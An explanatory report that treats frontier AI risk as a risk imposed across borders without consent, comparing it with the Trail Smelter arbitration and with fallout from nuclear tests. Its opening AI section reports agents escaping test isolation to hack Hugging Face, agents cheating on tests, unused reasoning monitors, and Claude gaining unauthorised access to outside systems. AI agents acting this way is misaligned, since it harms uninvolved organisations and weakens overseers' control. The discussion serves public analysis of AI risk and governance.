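# Catastrophic AI risk imposed across borders without global consent

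## How one developer's accepted risk falls on everyone

A few companies in a few countries build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some of their own executives and researchers think this work carries a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of harm ranging from mass death or worldwide disruption to human extinction. The companies largely decide for themselves how much of that risk is acceptable, but it falls on people everywhere, almost none of whom had any part in the decision. Law and ethics have long dealt with versions of this problem, mostly in cases of smoke, fallout and dirty water. An incident in the summer of 2026 was a small-scale example involving AI.

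### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models ran as agents, taking actions on a computer over many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI had put them in isolated environments with no internet connection, but they escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had nothing to do with the test. OpenAI explained in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal research model it had never meant to release was mainly responsible. The agents were cheating by looking outside their environments for the answers to the test questions. Many already had the answers and continued only because they misunderstood how OpenAI scored the test.

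The damage was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the company's public models.

More worryingly, the victim knew about the attack several days before the developer did. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and OpenAI took another day to connect its own agents to the break-in. It had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these tests. It later worked out that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. One internal team had already seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May.

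OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot", and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has had similar incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests that a misconfiguration had left connected to the open internet. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

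### From a company's decision to the rest of the world

OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards it puts on its public products, which is reasonable when testing what a model can do, and relied on isolation to contain the results. It had checked the isolation and thought it good enough. Nobody at OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI did accept the remaining risk. Hugging Face would suffer some of the harm if OpenAI's judgement was wrong, and it could not object because it had no way of knowing about the decision.

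A catastrophic risk would spread in the same way. A company works out what might go wrong with a model, adds safeguards, and decides to accept the remaining risk. It can also change its rules for making that decision. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the AI companies, charges that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy abandoned the company's earlier commitments to slow down or stop, on its own if necessary, when it could not give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the reply of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a defence of the change on grounds of flexibility. Whoever is right, Anthropic needed nobody else's permission to change the policy.

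Then the host state, which has jurisdiction over the work, lets it go ahead. For OpenAI and Anthropic that is the United States. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause because "the Chinese won't pause", Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Two weeks later President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI. The companies have had some influence on this. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a letter, signed by more than 1,100 employees of the two companies, Google DeepMind and Meta, that asked the US government to help build a way to slow development if needed, Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). But Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by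 Axios, points out that OpenAI has also worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

Borders would do very little to contain a catastrophe caused by misuse of AI or loss of control over it. In a case of misuse, someone who made a biological weapon with a model's help could release it in any country, and an infection would spread from there. Anthropic has filters to prevent that kind of help, but they did not run on 133 million contractor chats over the eleven months to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In a loss of control, AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can stop them. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Such agents could rent servers in one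 country as easily as in another.

The second route stays open even if a developer doesn't release its model. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was internal. Anthropic also has an internal model, "Model 2", which it does not plan to release and which appears to be more powerful than its best public model, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

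*Risk imposition* is exposing someone to a chance of harm by one's own choice, whether or not the harm follows. OpenAI imposed a risk on Hugging Face when it started the tests, and would have done so even if no agent had left the test environment. *Risk tolerance* is the highest probability of a given harm that a decision-maker will accept in return for a benefit. A company can reasonably set its own risk tolerance when it alone stands to lose, but a frontier AI developer in effect sets the tolerance for everyone.

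### Three kinds of consent

Imposing a risk on someone is not always wrong. Drivers, for example, impose some risk on pedestrians. Consent is one thing that can make imposing a risk acceptable, and it comes in three kinds.

A patient gives *actual consent* by signing a form after the surgeon explains the odds of a complication. In frontier AI, the companies' own staff come closest to giving it, because they know roughly what they are part of and can leave. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". No one has asked the eight billion or so people outside these companies for their consent.

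*Tacit consent* is agreement that people show by what they do. Someone who sits behind the goal at an ice hockey match, knowing that pucks sometimes fly into the crowd, accepts a small chance of a bruise, since they could have sat further back or stayed at home. Using a chatbot does not show consent to the risks of AI in the same way, because people cannot opt out of those risks. A farmer who has never used a chatbot faces the same chance of extinction as a daily user. Using today's model is also weak evidence that someone agrees to the training of a much more powerful one next year.

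*Hypothetical consent* is the agreement a person would give if asked. An ambulance crew treats an unconscious man on the assumption that he would want it. This is the most promising kind of consent for a defender of frontier AI, who can say that well-informed people would accept a small chance of disaster in exchange for cures and prosperity. They might, though their answer would depend heavily on the odds. But the crew relies on a guess because the man cannot answer, while most of the people exposed to AI risk could be asked. Exactly who should be asked is also disputed.

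### What developers say the odds are

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. Backing Coxon's statement, he recently put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, Axios reported. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave no number but wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

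Anthropic's official position sounds much calmer. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues through a chain of claims, each graded in words. For example, it calls undetected severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from such misalignment "somewhat likely to be mitigated". It rates the overall risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February.

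These two positions are compatible. The rating covers the models Anthropic had in July 2026, and Hubinger was talking about everything the industry might build in ten years. Small risks also add up. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is a constant 0.5% per half-year, which is surely too simple. A decade has twenty half-years, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%. A company could assess each half-year separately, find the risk low every time, and still contribute to a ten-year risk close to Hubinger's figure.

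None of this shows what odds the companies would refuse. Hubinger estimated the danger, not how much risk he would tolerate, and he was still working at Anthropic when he did so. Amodei defends that sort of choice by arguing that a careful company can move the whole industry towards better practice, and has far more influence if it is at the frontier. On this view, Anthropic should answer only for the difference it makes to the danger, which it might even reduce. The argument is serious, but it leaves the company to judge its own effect. Another of Anthropic's risk reports has a section on the benefits of its operating as a frontier company, followed by a "risk-benefit determination", so Anthropic both weighs the risks against the benefits and makes the decision.

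There is some evidence that developers limit the risk they accept. Nolan reports that after the summer's incidents, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic did so for several weeks. But the companies themselves decide when to pause and resume training.

### METR's check on the "low" rating

In October 2026, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk from misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were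 also not confident that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than a public reader would suppose.

The reviewers described their review as "relatively lightweight", and it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

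METR also reviewed a different danger, that AI takes over research and development, and reached much the same conclusions. In May, METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low for the February models but found Anthropic's evidence for this inadequate. That evidence included a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". By November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still thought the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

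The best outside check available supports a rating of "low" risk for mid-2026. But if the risk is low mainly because the models are too weak to do much harm, the rating will stop being valid as the companies improve them, which is their main purpose.

### Can anyone impose a risk that nobody can measure?

A sceptic might say it is premature to call this risk imposed, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate it. Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement, and another expert with the same information could say 0.1% without making any identifiable mistake. We can say that a drunk driver endangers other people because we have crash statistics. If a number that nobody can check were enough grounds for objection, anyone could object to anything. People once worried about many technologies that turned out fine, and requiring the world's permission for every speculative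 danger would have stopped most of them.

I̶t is true that the numbers are soft, and nobody should treat 10% as a measurement.

People can expose each other to dangers whose odds they do not know. If a factory owner buries unlabelled drums of chemicals beside a neighbour's well, no chemist can say how likely the water is to become contaminated, because nobody knows what is in the drums. The neighbour still has a complaint, and "you can't prove the probability" is a poor answer from the person who buried them. Not knowing the odds makes it harder to say how serious the imposition is, but the risk still exists.

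The companies also can't easily use the sceptic's argument. Anthropic relies on a judgement that the risk is low when it continues building, so other people can reasonably question that judgement.

The sceptic is right that there has to be a threshold, since otherwise even small risks, such as lighting a bonfire, would need public consent. A story about how something could go wrong should not be enough on its own. But frontier AI developers say publicly that the danger is real, and AI agents have already left a test and broken into a stranger's computers. The July incident is evidence of how control can fail, though it is little evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Together, these facts seem enough to call frontier AI development a risk imposition, but they don't establish how large the risk is.

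The report next uses a smelter, nuclear tests, pulp mills and the climate limits as precedents because in each case activity in one country exposed people in others to harm, and the dispute left a public record of what those people could demand. The four cases cover compensation, a halt to the activity, consultation before it starts, and a limit that states agree on.

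## The Trail Smelter and the no-harm principle

Trail, a town in British Columbia on the Columbia River about seven miles north of the American border, has had a smelter since 1896. In the 1920s and 1930s, its fumes drifted down the valley into Washington State and damaged farms and forests. International lawyers usually trace the *no-harm principle* to the ruling in the dispute that followed. Under this principle, a state must take care to prevent significant *transboundary harm*, which is harm in one state, or in areas beyond any state, that comes from activity under another state's jurisdiction. The principle is part of customary international law, which binds states because they generally follow it and believe they are obliged to, even if they have signed no treaty.

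### Fumes across the border

The Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company of Canada took over the Trail smelter in 1906 and kept enlarging it. Smelting lead and zinc ore gives off sulphur dioxide, which harms plants. The smelter emitted about 4,700 tons of sulphur a month in 1924 and nearly 10,000 by 1930, according to the arbitrators' awards in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941). The company also built two 409-foot stacks. The United States argued that the stacks spread the damage further into Washington, but Canada denied this.

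J. H. Stroh, who farmed a few miles south of the border, made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, concluded that it was doing damage, and paid farmers individually for about two years. The payments stopped after local people formed a Citizens' Protective Association in August 1928. Its members could not settle without the written consent of most of the board. By then the US government had taken up the complaint.

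The two governments referred the matter to the International Joint Commission, an advisory body created under a 1909 treaty on boundary waters. In February 1931 it unanimously recommended $350,000 in compensation for all damage up to 1 January 1932, and told the company to build plants that would turn some of the sulphur into acid. The company built them, and emissions fell to 3,400 tons a month in 1932, partly because of the Depression, but doubled to 6,800 tons a month by 1935.

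The United States had complained again in 1933, and on 15 April 1935 the two governments signed a convention at Ottawa. Canada agreed to pay the $350,000 and did so that November. Three arbitrators, an American, a Canadian and a Belgian, would decide whether the smelter had done damage since the start of 1932 and what Canada owed for it, whether the smelter had to stop causing damage, what rules it should operate under, and whether those decisions called for any further payment.

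### What the damage was worth

The United States claimed about $2.1 million, including interest. In April 1938 the tribunal awarded $78,000 for the period from January 1932 to October 1937, of which $16,000 was for timber and the rest for farmland and other land.

Much of the gap arose because damage was hard to prove. Everyone agreed the trees were in poor condition, but American experts mostly blamed sulphur dioxide while Canadian experts blamed insects, drought, logging and fire. The tribunal believed all the experts were honest. Neither government had surveyed the timber at the start of 1932, so nobody could say exactly how much had died since. The tribunal rejected the claims for livestock and for property in the town of Northport as unproven. It also gave nothing to businesses whose customers had become poorer, because that loss was too indirect.

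Once the tribunal had found damage, though, it accepted a reasonable approximation of the loss. It followed a US Supreme Court decision allowing such estimates so that wrongdoers would not escape payment when a loss is hard to calculate.

In its second award, in March 1941, the tribunal found no proven damage between October 1937 and October 1940 and rejected a claim for another $34,807. Canada's total bill was therefore $428,000, plus interest on the second sum.

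### The rule and its American sources

The case is famous for a rule in the 1941 award. The tribunal held that, under both international law and US law, no state has the right to use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes "injury by fumes" to another state's territory or to property or people there. The rule applies only if the case is "of serious consequence" and the injury is shown by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases.

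The arbitrators knew of no international decision on air or water pollution. But the convention required them to apply US law as well as international law, and the US Supreme Court had long heard disputes between American states. In *Missouri v. Illinois* (1906) and *New York v. New Jersey* (1921), two cases about sewage, the Court had refused to act against a state unless the injury was serious and the proof was clear. The arbitrators took both conditions from the Court's decisions.

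The closest match was *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper* (1907), in which Georgia sued over fumes from two smelters just across its border with Tennessee. The Supreme Court called it "a fair and reasonable demand on the part of a sovereign" that outsiders should not foul its air on a large scale. It added that a state could insist on an end to the pollution instead of taking money, even if stopping it caused disaster elsewhere. By that reasoning, the United States could perhaps have demanded that the Trail smelter close. But the larger of the two Tennessee smelters later agreed to pay annual compensation, and the Court's 1915 order against the other was meant only to "diminish materially the present probability of damage". The Trail tribunal's decision was closer to this milder 1915 order.

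The tribunal also discussed a Swiss case in which the canton of Solothurn had sued its neighbour Aargau over a shooting range that endangered Solothurn's territory. Switzerland's federal court banned the shooting, then allowed it to resume once Aargau had made the range safer. Solothurn wanted all danger removed, but the court thought this went too far. So the arbitrators had an example of a court dealing with risk before anyone was hurt, but the rule they wrote was about injury.

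### A smelter that kept running

The arbitrators saw their task as finding a solution that would "allow the continuance of the operation of the Trail Smelter" while preventing damage as far as anyone could foresee. In 1938 they did not know enough to write rules that would do this. The governments gave them until the end of 1940, and two scientists ran experiments at Canada's expense, using balloons, aeroplanes and automatic gas recorders.

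The scientists found that in calm weather, especially in the early morning, the gas could collect in a layer high above the valley floor. When the sun warmed the ground, the air mixed and the gas came down over many miles at once. A recorder near the smelter gave little warning, so the only protection was to emit less beforehand.

The permanent regime of 1941 capped hourly emissions according to the season, the time of day, the wind and the turbulence of the air. The cap ranged from zero, around dawn when turbulence was low and the wind unfavourable, to 11 tons of sulphur an hour. A recorder six miles from the smelter sent its readings to the plant. During the growing season, the plant had to cut emissions by four tons an hour if the recorder showed 0.3 parts per million or more for two consecutive twenty-minute periods and the wind was unfavourable. If turbulence was also low, the plant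 had to stop emitting. These restrictions lasted until the reading had been at or below 0.2 for an hour. Both governments received monthly records and could send inspectors, and after 1942 either could ask a panel of scientists to change the rules.

The United States had wanted a tougher rule, with a fixed payment whenever the gas passed certain concentrations. The tribunal refused because this would "unduly and unnecessarily hamper" the smelter. A few weeks after the award, the scientists noticed that the zero limits, taken literally, would often shut the whole plant, since some gas always escapes from the furnaces. They explained that the limits applied only to the roasting plants, and the arbitrators confirmed this in May 1941.

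The regime therefore let some fumes cross the border. The smelter had to avoid causing "any damage through fumes" in Washington, but the tribunal defined damage as harm for which a private person could recover money in an American court. People in Washington had to tolerate harm that was slighter or harder to prove. If recoverable damage still occurred under the regime, compensation would follow once the two governments had arranged how to handle claims. This seems a sensible arrangement for a smelter, though the people who lived with the remaining harm did not negotiate it themselves.

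### The Harmon Doctrine

A state that did not want such limits could have appealed to absolute sovereignty. In 1895 Mexico complained that American farmers were taking so much water from the Rio Grande that little reached the Mexican side. Judson Harmon, the US Attorney General, advised that international law did not oblige the United States to leave Mexico any, because a nation's sovereignty within its own territory is absolute. This became known as the Harmon Doctrine. If the doctrine had applied to air, Stroh would have had to rely on Canada's goodwill.

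Even at the time, the United States did not fully act on Harmon's advice. In a 1906 treaty it promised Mexico a share of the river while denying that it owed one. In the Trail dispute, the United States needed a limit on Canada's sovereignty, and Canada did not dispute the general principle that states must protect each other from injurious acts. The arbitrators pointed out that both countries should want a moderate rule, because an American company might one day damage Canada.

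### From one valley to a general rule

Like any arbitral award, the Trail Smelter decision bound only its parties, the United States and Canada, and it dealt only with fumes. The broader no-harm principle came from later courts and conferences.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court for disputes between states, decided *Corfu Channel* in 1949. Two British warships had hit mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and more than forty sailors died. The court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the minefield and had given no warning. It said that every state has a duty not to knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. Although the case did not involve pollution, the ruling gave the idea behind Trail the support of a permanent court.

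Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration, adopted by a UN conference in 1972, gave the idea its modern wording. Under it, states have a sovereign right to exploit their own resources and a responsibility to ensure that activities within their jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states or of areas beyond national jurisdiction. This went well beyond Trail because it covered any environmental damage, protected places such as the high seas that belong to no one, and left out the tribunal's two limits. Principle 2 of the Rio Declaration (1992) repeated it almost word for word, but added "developmental" policies to its mention of states' environmental policies.

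Neither declaration was binding. In *Pandemic as Transboundary Harm* (2023), the law professor Russell Miller overstates Stockholm's status by listing it among the treaties that codified the principle. His other examples are better, especially the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, a binding treaty that uses the same words.

The most cited authority for treating the principle as customary law is a 1996 advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice. The UN General Assembly had asked the court whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was ever lawful. The court said that states have a general obligation to ensure that activities within their jurisdiction and control respect the environment beyond their borders, and that this was "now part of the corpus of international law relating to the environment". It gave very little evidence of what states actually did. But the court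 did not find that environmental law specifically prohibited nuclear weapons. It treated environmental damage as something for states to weigh when judging whether an attack was necessary and proportionate. In a 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the court confirmed the customary duty and applied it to greenhouse gases.

The principle had also become more clearly preventive. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed draft articles on hazardous activities. They require a state to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant transboundary harm, or at least to minimise the risk. Under this standard of *due diligence*, a state can be at fault for careless regulation but is not liable for every accident. The articles also contain duties to assess risks and consult neighbours, which were central to the later dispute over pulp mills on the River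 Uruguay.

### How much law can one award carry?

Some scholars doubt that Trail can support all this. Sophie Capicchiano Young calls its value as a precedent "somewhat inflated". Canada had agreed to arbitrate and, in the convention, had already accepted international responsibility for the damage. Few states that cause transboundary harm do the same. Rebecca Bratspies goes further and argues that the tribunal never decided that Canada was responsible for the smelter's actions.

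Miller disagrees with Bratspies, and the tribunal's decision supports him on this point. The tribunal wrote that Canada was "responsible in international law for the conduct of the Trail Smelter" and had a duty to control the smelter apart from the convention.

But the order of events weakens the precedent. Canada agreed to the $350,000 in 1935, and the tribunal awarded the $78,000 in 1938, three years before it stated the rule. In the 1938 award, it expressly declined to decide whether the fumes had violated American sovereignty under international law, because the convention already settled who would pay. The 1941 award found no new damage, so none of Canada's payments were based on the rule. Miller, by contrast, describes the arbitrators announcing the rule and then applying it, with compensation as one of the results. The rule did support the order to prevent future damage, and with it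 the operating regime.

Miller's better argument is that the no-harm principle is customary law, which Trail usefully illustrates but need not have created. This seems right, but the argument then depends on what states do, and their record is mixed. When the Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine spread radioactive fallout across Europe in 1986, no government brought a legal claim against the Soviet Union. States and the International Court of Justice have affirmed the duty so often that its existence is now hard to dispute, at least for environmental harm, but there is much less evidence that a state that breaches it will have to pay compensation.

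### The slag in the river

The Trail regime also left out a large part of the smelter's pollution: the slag, a solid waste from smelting, that the company was dumping into the Columbia River. The United States raised this with the arbitrators but, according to the United Nations text of the 1938 award, produced no evidence on which they could base a finding. Canada argued that the convention covered only fumes. The tribunal left the question open.

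The dumping continued until 1995. In *Confederated Tribes of the Colville Reservation v. Teck Cominco Metals Ltd*, Judge Gould (2025) cited the trial court's figures, which show that the smelter dumped about 400 tons of slag a day from 1930, almost ten million tons in all, containing 255,000 tons of zinc and 7,300 tons of lead. Its liquid waste contained more metal, including about 200 tons of mercury.

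The Colville tribes' reservation lies along the river in Washington. In 2004 two of their members, Joseph Pakootas and Donald Michel, sued the smelter's owner, by then called Teck Cominco, in an American court. The tribes and Washington State joined the case, *Pakootas v. Teck Cominco*. The claim relied on a 1980 American law that makes polluters pay for cleaning up hazardous waste, not on the no-harm principle, and this time there was no arbitration between governments.

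The court found Teck liable and awarded the tribes about $8.6 million, all for investigating the pollution, lawyers' fees and interest. In June 2019 the US Supreme Court refused to hear Teck's appeal, *Teck Metals Ltd. v. Confederated Tribes of Colville Reservation*. The tribes also want compensation for what their members lost while the river was contaminated, including fishing trips they did not make because of mercury warnings. A trial judge threw out that claim, ruling that these were cultural losses. In September 2025 Gould and two colleagues reversed the decision and sent the claim to trial. Teck went back to the Supreme Court in July 2026, and the justices have asked for the US government's views, as reported in Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Tribal River Claims*.

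The Trail arbitration gave the tribes very little, because the arbitrators dealt only with claims between governments and their regime controlled only the pollutant those governments had disputed. More than twenty years after Pakootas and Michel sued, the tribes are still waiting for a trial on what their members lost.

The Trail Smelter rule dealt with an injury that had already happened and that people could measure and repair. Farmers could compare harvests, recorders could track the gas, and money could make up for a poor crop. The arbitrators could also spend more than two years experimenting while the smelter ran, because a mistake would only damage some alfalfa or timber. If an AI catastrophe killed a large part of humanity, clear and convincing evidence of the harm would come too late to prevent it, and no payment could repair it. The modern duty of prevention fits such a danger better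 than the 1941 rule does, although whether it binds the states that host AI developers is a separate question.

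## Atmospheric nuclear tests

Between 1945 and 1980, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China exploded about 500 nuclear devices in the air, under water or in space. They did not ask the rest of the world first. Radioactive fallout reached every country and still gives everyone on Earth a tiny dose of radiation. The damage was obvious close to the test sites, but elsewhere nobody can say which cancers the fallout caused. Before the first test, in July 1945, American scientists also had to consider whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the whole atmosphere.

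### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, a group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss whether an atomic bomb would work. One of them, Edward Teller, wondered if the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, so each reaction might set off others until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the laboratory that built the bomb, went to see his superior, Arthur Compton, and the two concluded that they needed more experiments (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). Hans Bethe, the group's authority on fusion, did a calculation and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", as he told the journalist John Horgan in a 1991 interview (Horgan, 2023, *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*).

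The best-known calculation is a secret report that Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote in 1946, a year after the first test. They compared how fast fusing nitrogen would produce energy with how fast the hot air would lose energy as radiation. If the losses were always larger, the reaction would die out. They deliberately exaggerated the danger, for instance by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react about as easily as their size allows. The losses were still larger at every temperature. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan published with the interview, says the narrowest margin was a factor of about 1.6. That was at tens of billions of degrees, far hotter than any bomb they were considering could make the air.

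The three physicists' conclusion was less confident than this suggests. In their last lines, which Wellerstein quotes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, they wrote that it was "unreasonable to expect" the reaction to spread, but that "the complexity of the argument" and the lack of experiments made more work highly desirable. Later work supported them. Measurements in the 1950s found that nitrogen fuses less readily than they had assumed, and a 1979 study concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances. But nobody had those results in 1945, and Teller wrote that October that the risk had been greater at the first test because the scientists were extrapolating further from what they knew.

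People still quote a three-in-a-million chance of disaster, but no known calculation gives that number, and it is worthless as an estimate of the danger. It comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. In the passage reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was "slightly less". The physicist Adrian Kent points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that the 1946 report contains no probability and nothing from which to work one out. Bethe told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

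Buck's account is useful as evidence of Compton's risk tolerance. Compton never corrected it, so Kent infers that he really did think a risk of about three in a million was borderline acceptable. Some researchers have since named a proposed measure of AI risk the "Compton constant". About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations. Compton also told Buck that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, which is hard to reconcile with accepting any such risk. Whatever level of risk he really found acceptable, the project was secret and the public had no say in the decision.

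### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It governed these Pacific islands as a trustee for the United Nations and had promised to protect the inhabitants' health. According to the Atomic Archive's *"Bravo" Both Triumphs and Fails*, the bomb exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT (15 megatons), more than twice what its designers expected. The designers had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel would hardly react. Fallout contaminated more than 7,000 square miles.

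About five hours after the explosion, white powder began to fall on Rongelap, an inhabited atoll east of Bikini. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* recounts that people played in it and some ate it. US forces later evacuated 236 islanders and 28 American servicemen, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test*. The US Atomic Energy Commission then announced that the test had been "routine" and that there were no burns. The Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation* contrasts this statement with a letter from an American corporal who had seen evacuated islanders with burns.

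An archived account, *The Bravo Accident*, attributes the accident to an unexpected shift in the wind. But it also records that by midnight the forecast had become unfavourable and the task force had ordered its own ships 50 miles further out. According to *US tests in the Marshall Islands* (Makhijani, 2022), the forecast a few hours before the explosion put Rongelap directly in the path of the fallout, and the military neither evacuated nor warned the people there. The commanders could not have known how powerful the bomb would be, but they knew enough about the danger to move their own ships.

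The US National Cancer Institute estimated that fallout from all the American tests might account for up to 1.6% of cancers among Marshallese people alive between 1948 and 1970. The National Security Archive reports that the share was 55% for the 82 people on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae. Fallout also landed on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, about 80 miles east of the test site. Its 23 crew members came home with radiation sickness, and one of them, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. In January 1955 the United States paid Japan $2 million without accepting legal liability.

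In April 1954 more than a hundred Marshallese petitioned the UN Trusteeship Council, which supervised trust territories, to stop the tests at once. If that was impossible, they asked for proper precautions and payment for the land and possessions they would lose. The Council expressed regret in July but left it to the United States to decide whether world peace required more tests, and recommended only that it take precautions. The United States kept testing in the Marshall Islands until 1958, exploding 67 devices there in all.

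Compensation came late and did not cover the damages awarded. A 1986 agreement between the United States and the Marshall Islands created a $150 million fund and a Nuclear Claims Tribunal, which awarded more than $2 billion. By the early 2000s the tribunal no longer had enough money to pay its awards in full, according to the Nuclear Museum. The agreement let the Marshall Islands ask for more if circumstances changed, but the US Supreme Court turned down a Marshallese petition in 2010. In 2014 the country sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to pursue disarmament. The court dismissed the last of those cases in 2016 without deciding whether any of the states had broken the law.

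### How a tiny dose becomes a death toll

The doses on Rongelap were large enough to make people visibly ill, but doses in the rest of the world were tiny, and most of the expected harm comes from carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon. An exploding bomb releases neutrons that turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14. Wiescher and Langanke note that Teller and his colleagues left this reaction out of their 1946 report. Plants take in carbon-14, people eat the plants, and it decays inside their bodies. Carbon-14 takes 5,700 years to decay by half.

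Scientists estimate the toll by multiplying three things: the average dose, the number of people who receive it, and the risk per unit of dose. They measure dose in sieverts, a unit that takes account of how much harm different kinds of radiation do. The UN's scientific committee on radiation has estimated that carbon-14 from all the tests will eventually give the world's population a combined dose of 26 million sieverts. The committee assumed a future population of 10 billion, so this is 0.0026 sieverts per head, spread over thousands of years. People get about that much from natural sources every year. In 2006 the US National Academies put the risk of cancer at 5% to 20% per sievert. At the lower figure:

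0.0026 sieverts × 10 billion people × 0.05 cancers per sievert = 1.3 million cancers

The higher figure gives 5.2 million cancers. *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* (von Hippel, 2022) uses this method. About half of these cancers would be fatal at the death rates the Academies used, though better treatment could lower that share. Other radioactive products of the tests, such as strontium-90 and caesium-137, add about 4 million sieverts to the combined dose, most of which people have already received.

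Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, made a similar calculation in *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects* (1958). He estimated that each megaton exploded in the air would eventually kill or seriously harm about 10,000 people, 6,600 of them through carbon-14. For the 50 megatons he thought countries had already tested, he put the total at about 500,000 people. Von Hippel scales up the carbon-14 part to the 440 megatons that countries had exploded by 1980 and gets 3 million, in the middle of the modern range. The close match is partly luck, because Sakharov assumed a future population of 30 billion, which was probably far too high, and a cancer risk of 1% to 2% per sievert, which now looks too low.

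The most recent large study is *Is it Safe?* (Casey-Maslen, Østern and colleagues, 2025), written for the charity Norwegian People's Aid. It estimates that the tests will cause at least two million extra cancer deaths, a quarter of which have already happened, and a similar number of deaths from heart disease and strokes. AFP's *'They poisoned us'* (2026) reported the total as at least four million. Two million cancer deaths is plausible, but "at least" is too strong, because combining the UN doses with the Academies' range of risks gives about 750,000 to 3 million.

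### Do very small doses cause cancer?

These tolls depend on the assumption that risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose. Much of the evidence comes from survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, many of whom received far larger doses all at once. Below about 0.1 sieverts, any extra cancers are hard to distinguish from the many that occur anyway. The French academies of science and medicine argued in 2005 that cells repair small amounts of damage, so a straight line drawn from high doses overstates the danger. The US National Academies kept the straight-line assumption in a review a year later. A 2023 study of more than 300,000 nuclear workers found that cancer deaths rose with dose even below 0.1 sieverts, but the workers' doses were mostly well above anything from worldwide fallout.

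The UN radiation committee has advised against multiplying very low doses by very large populations to predict deaths, but others do this with its figures. The argument has also become political. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the US nuclear regulator to reconsider its use of the straight-line model.

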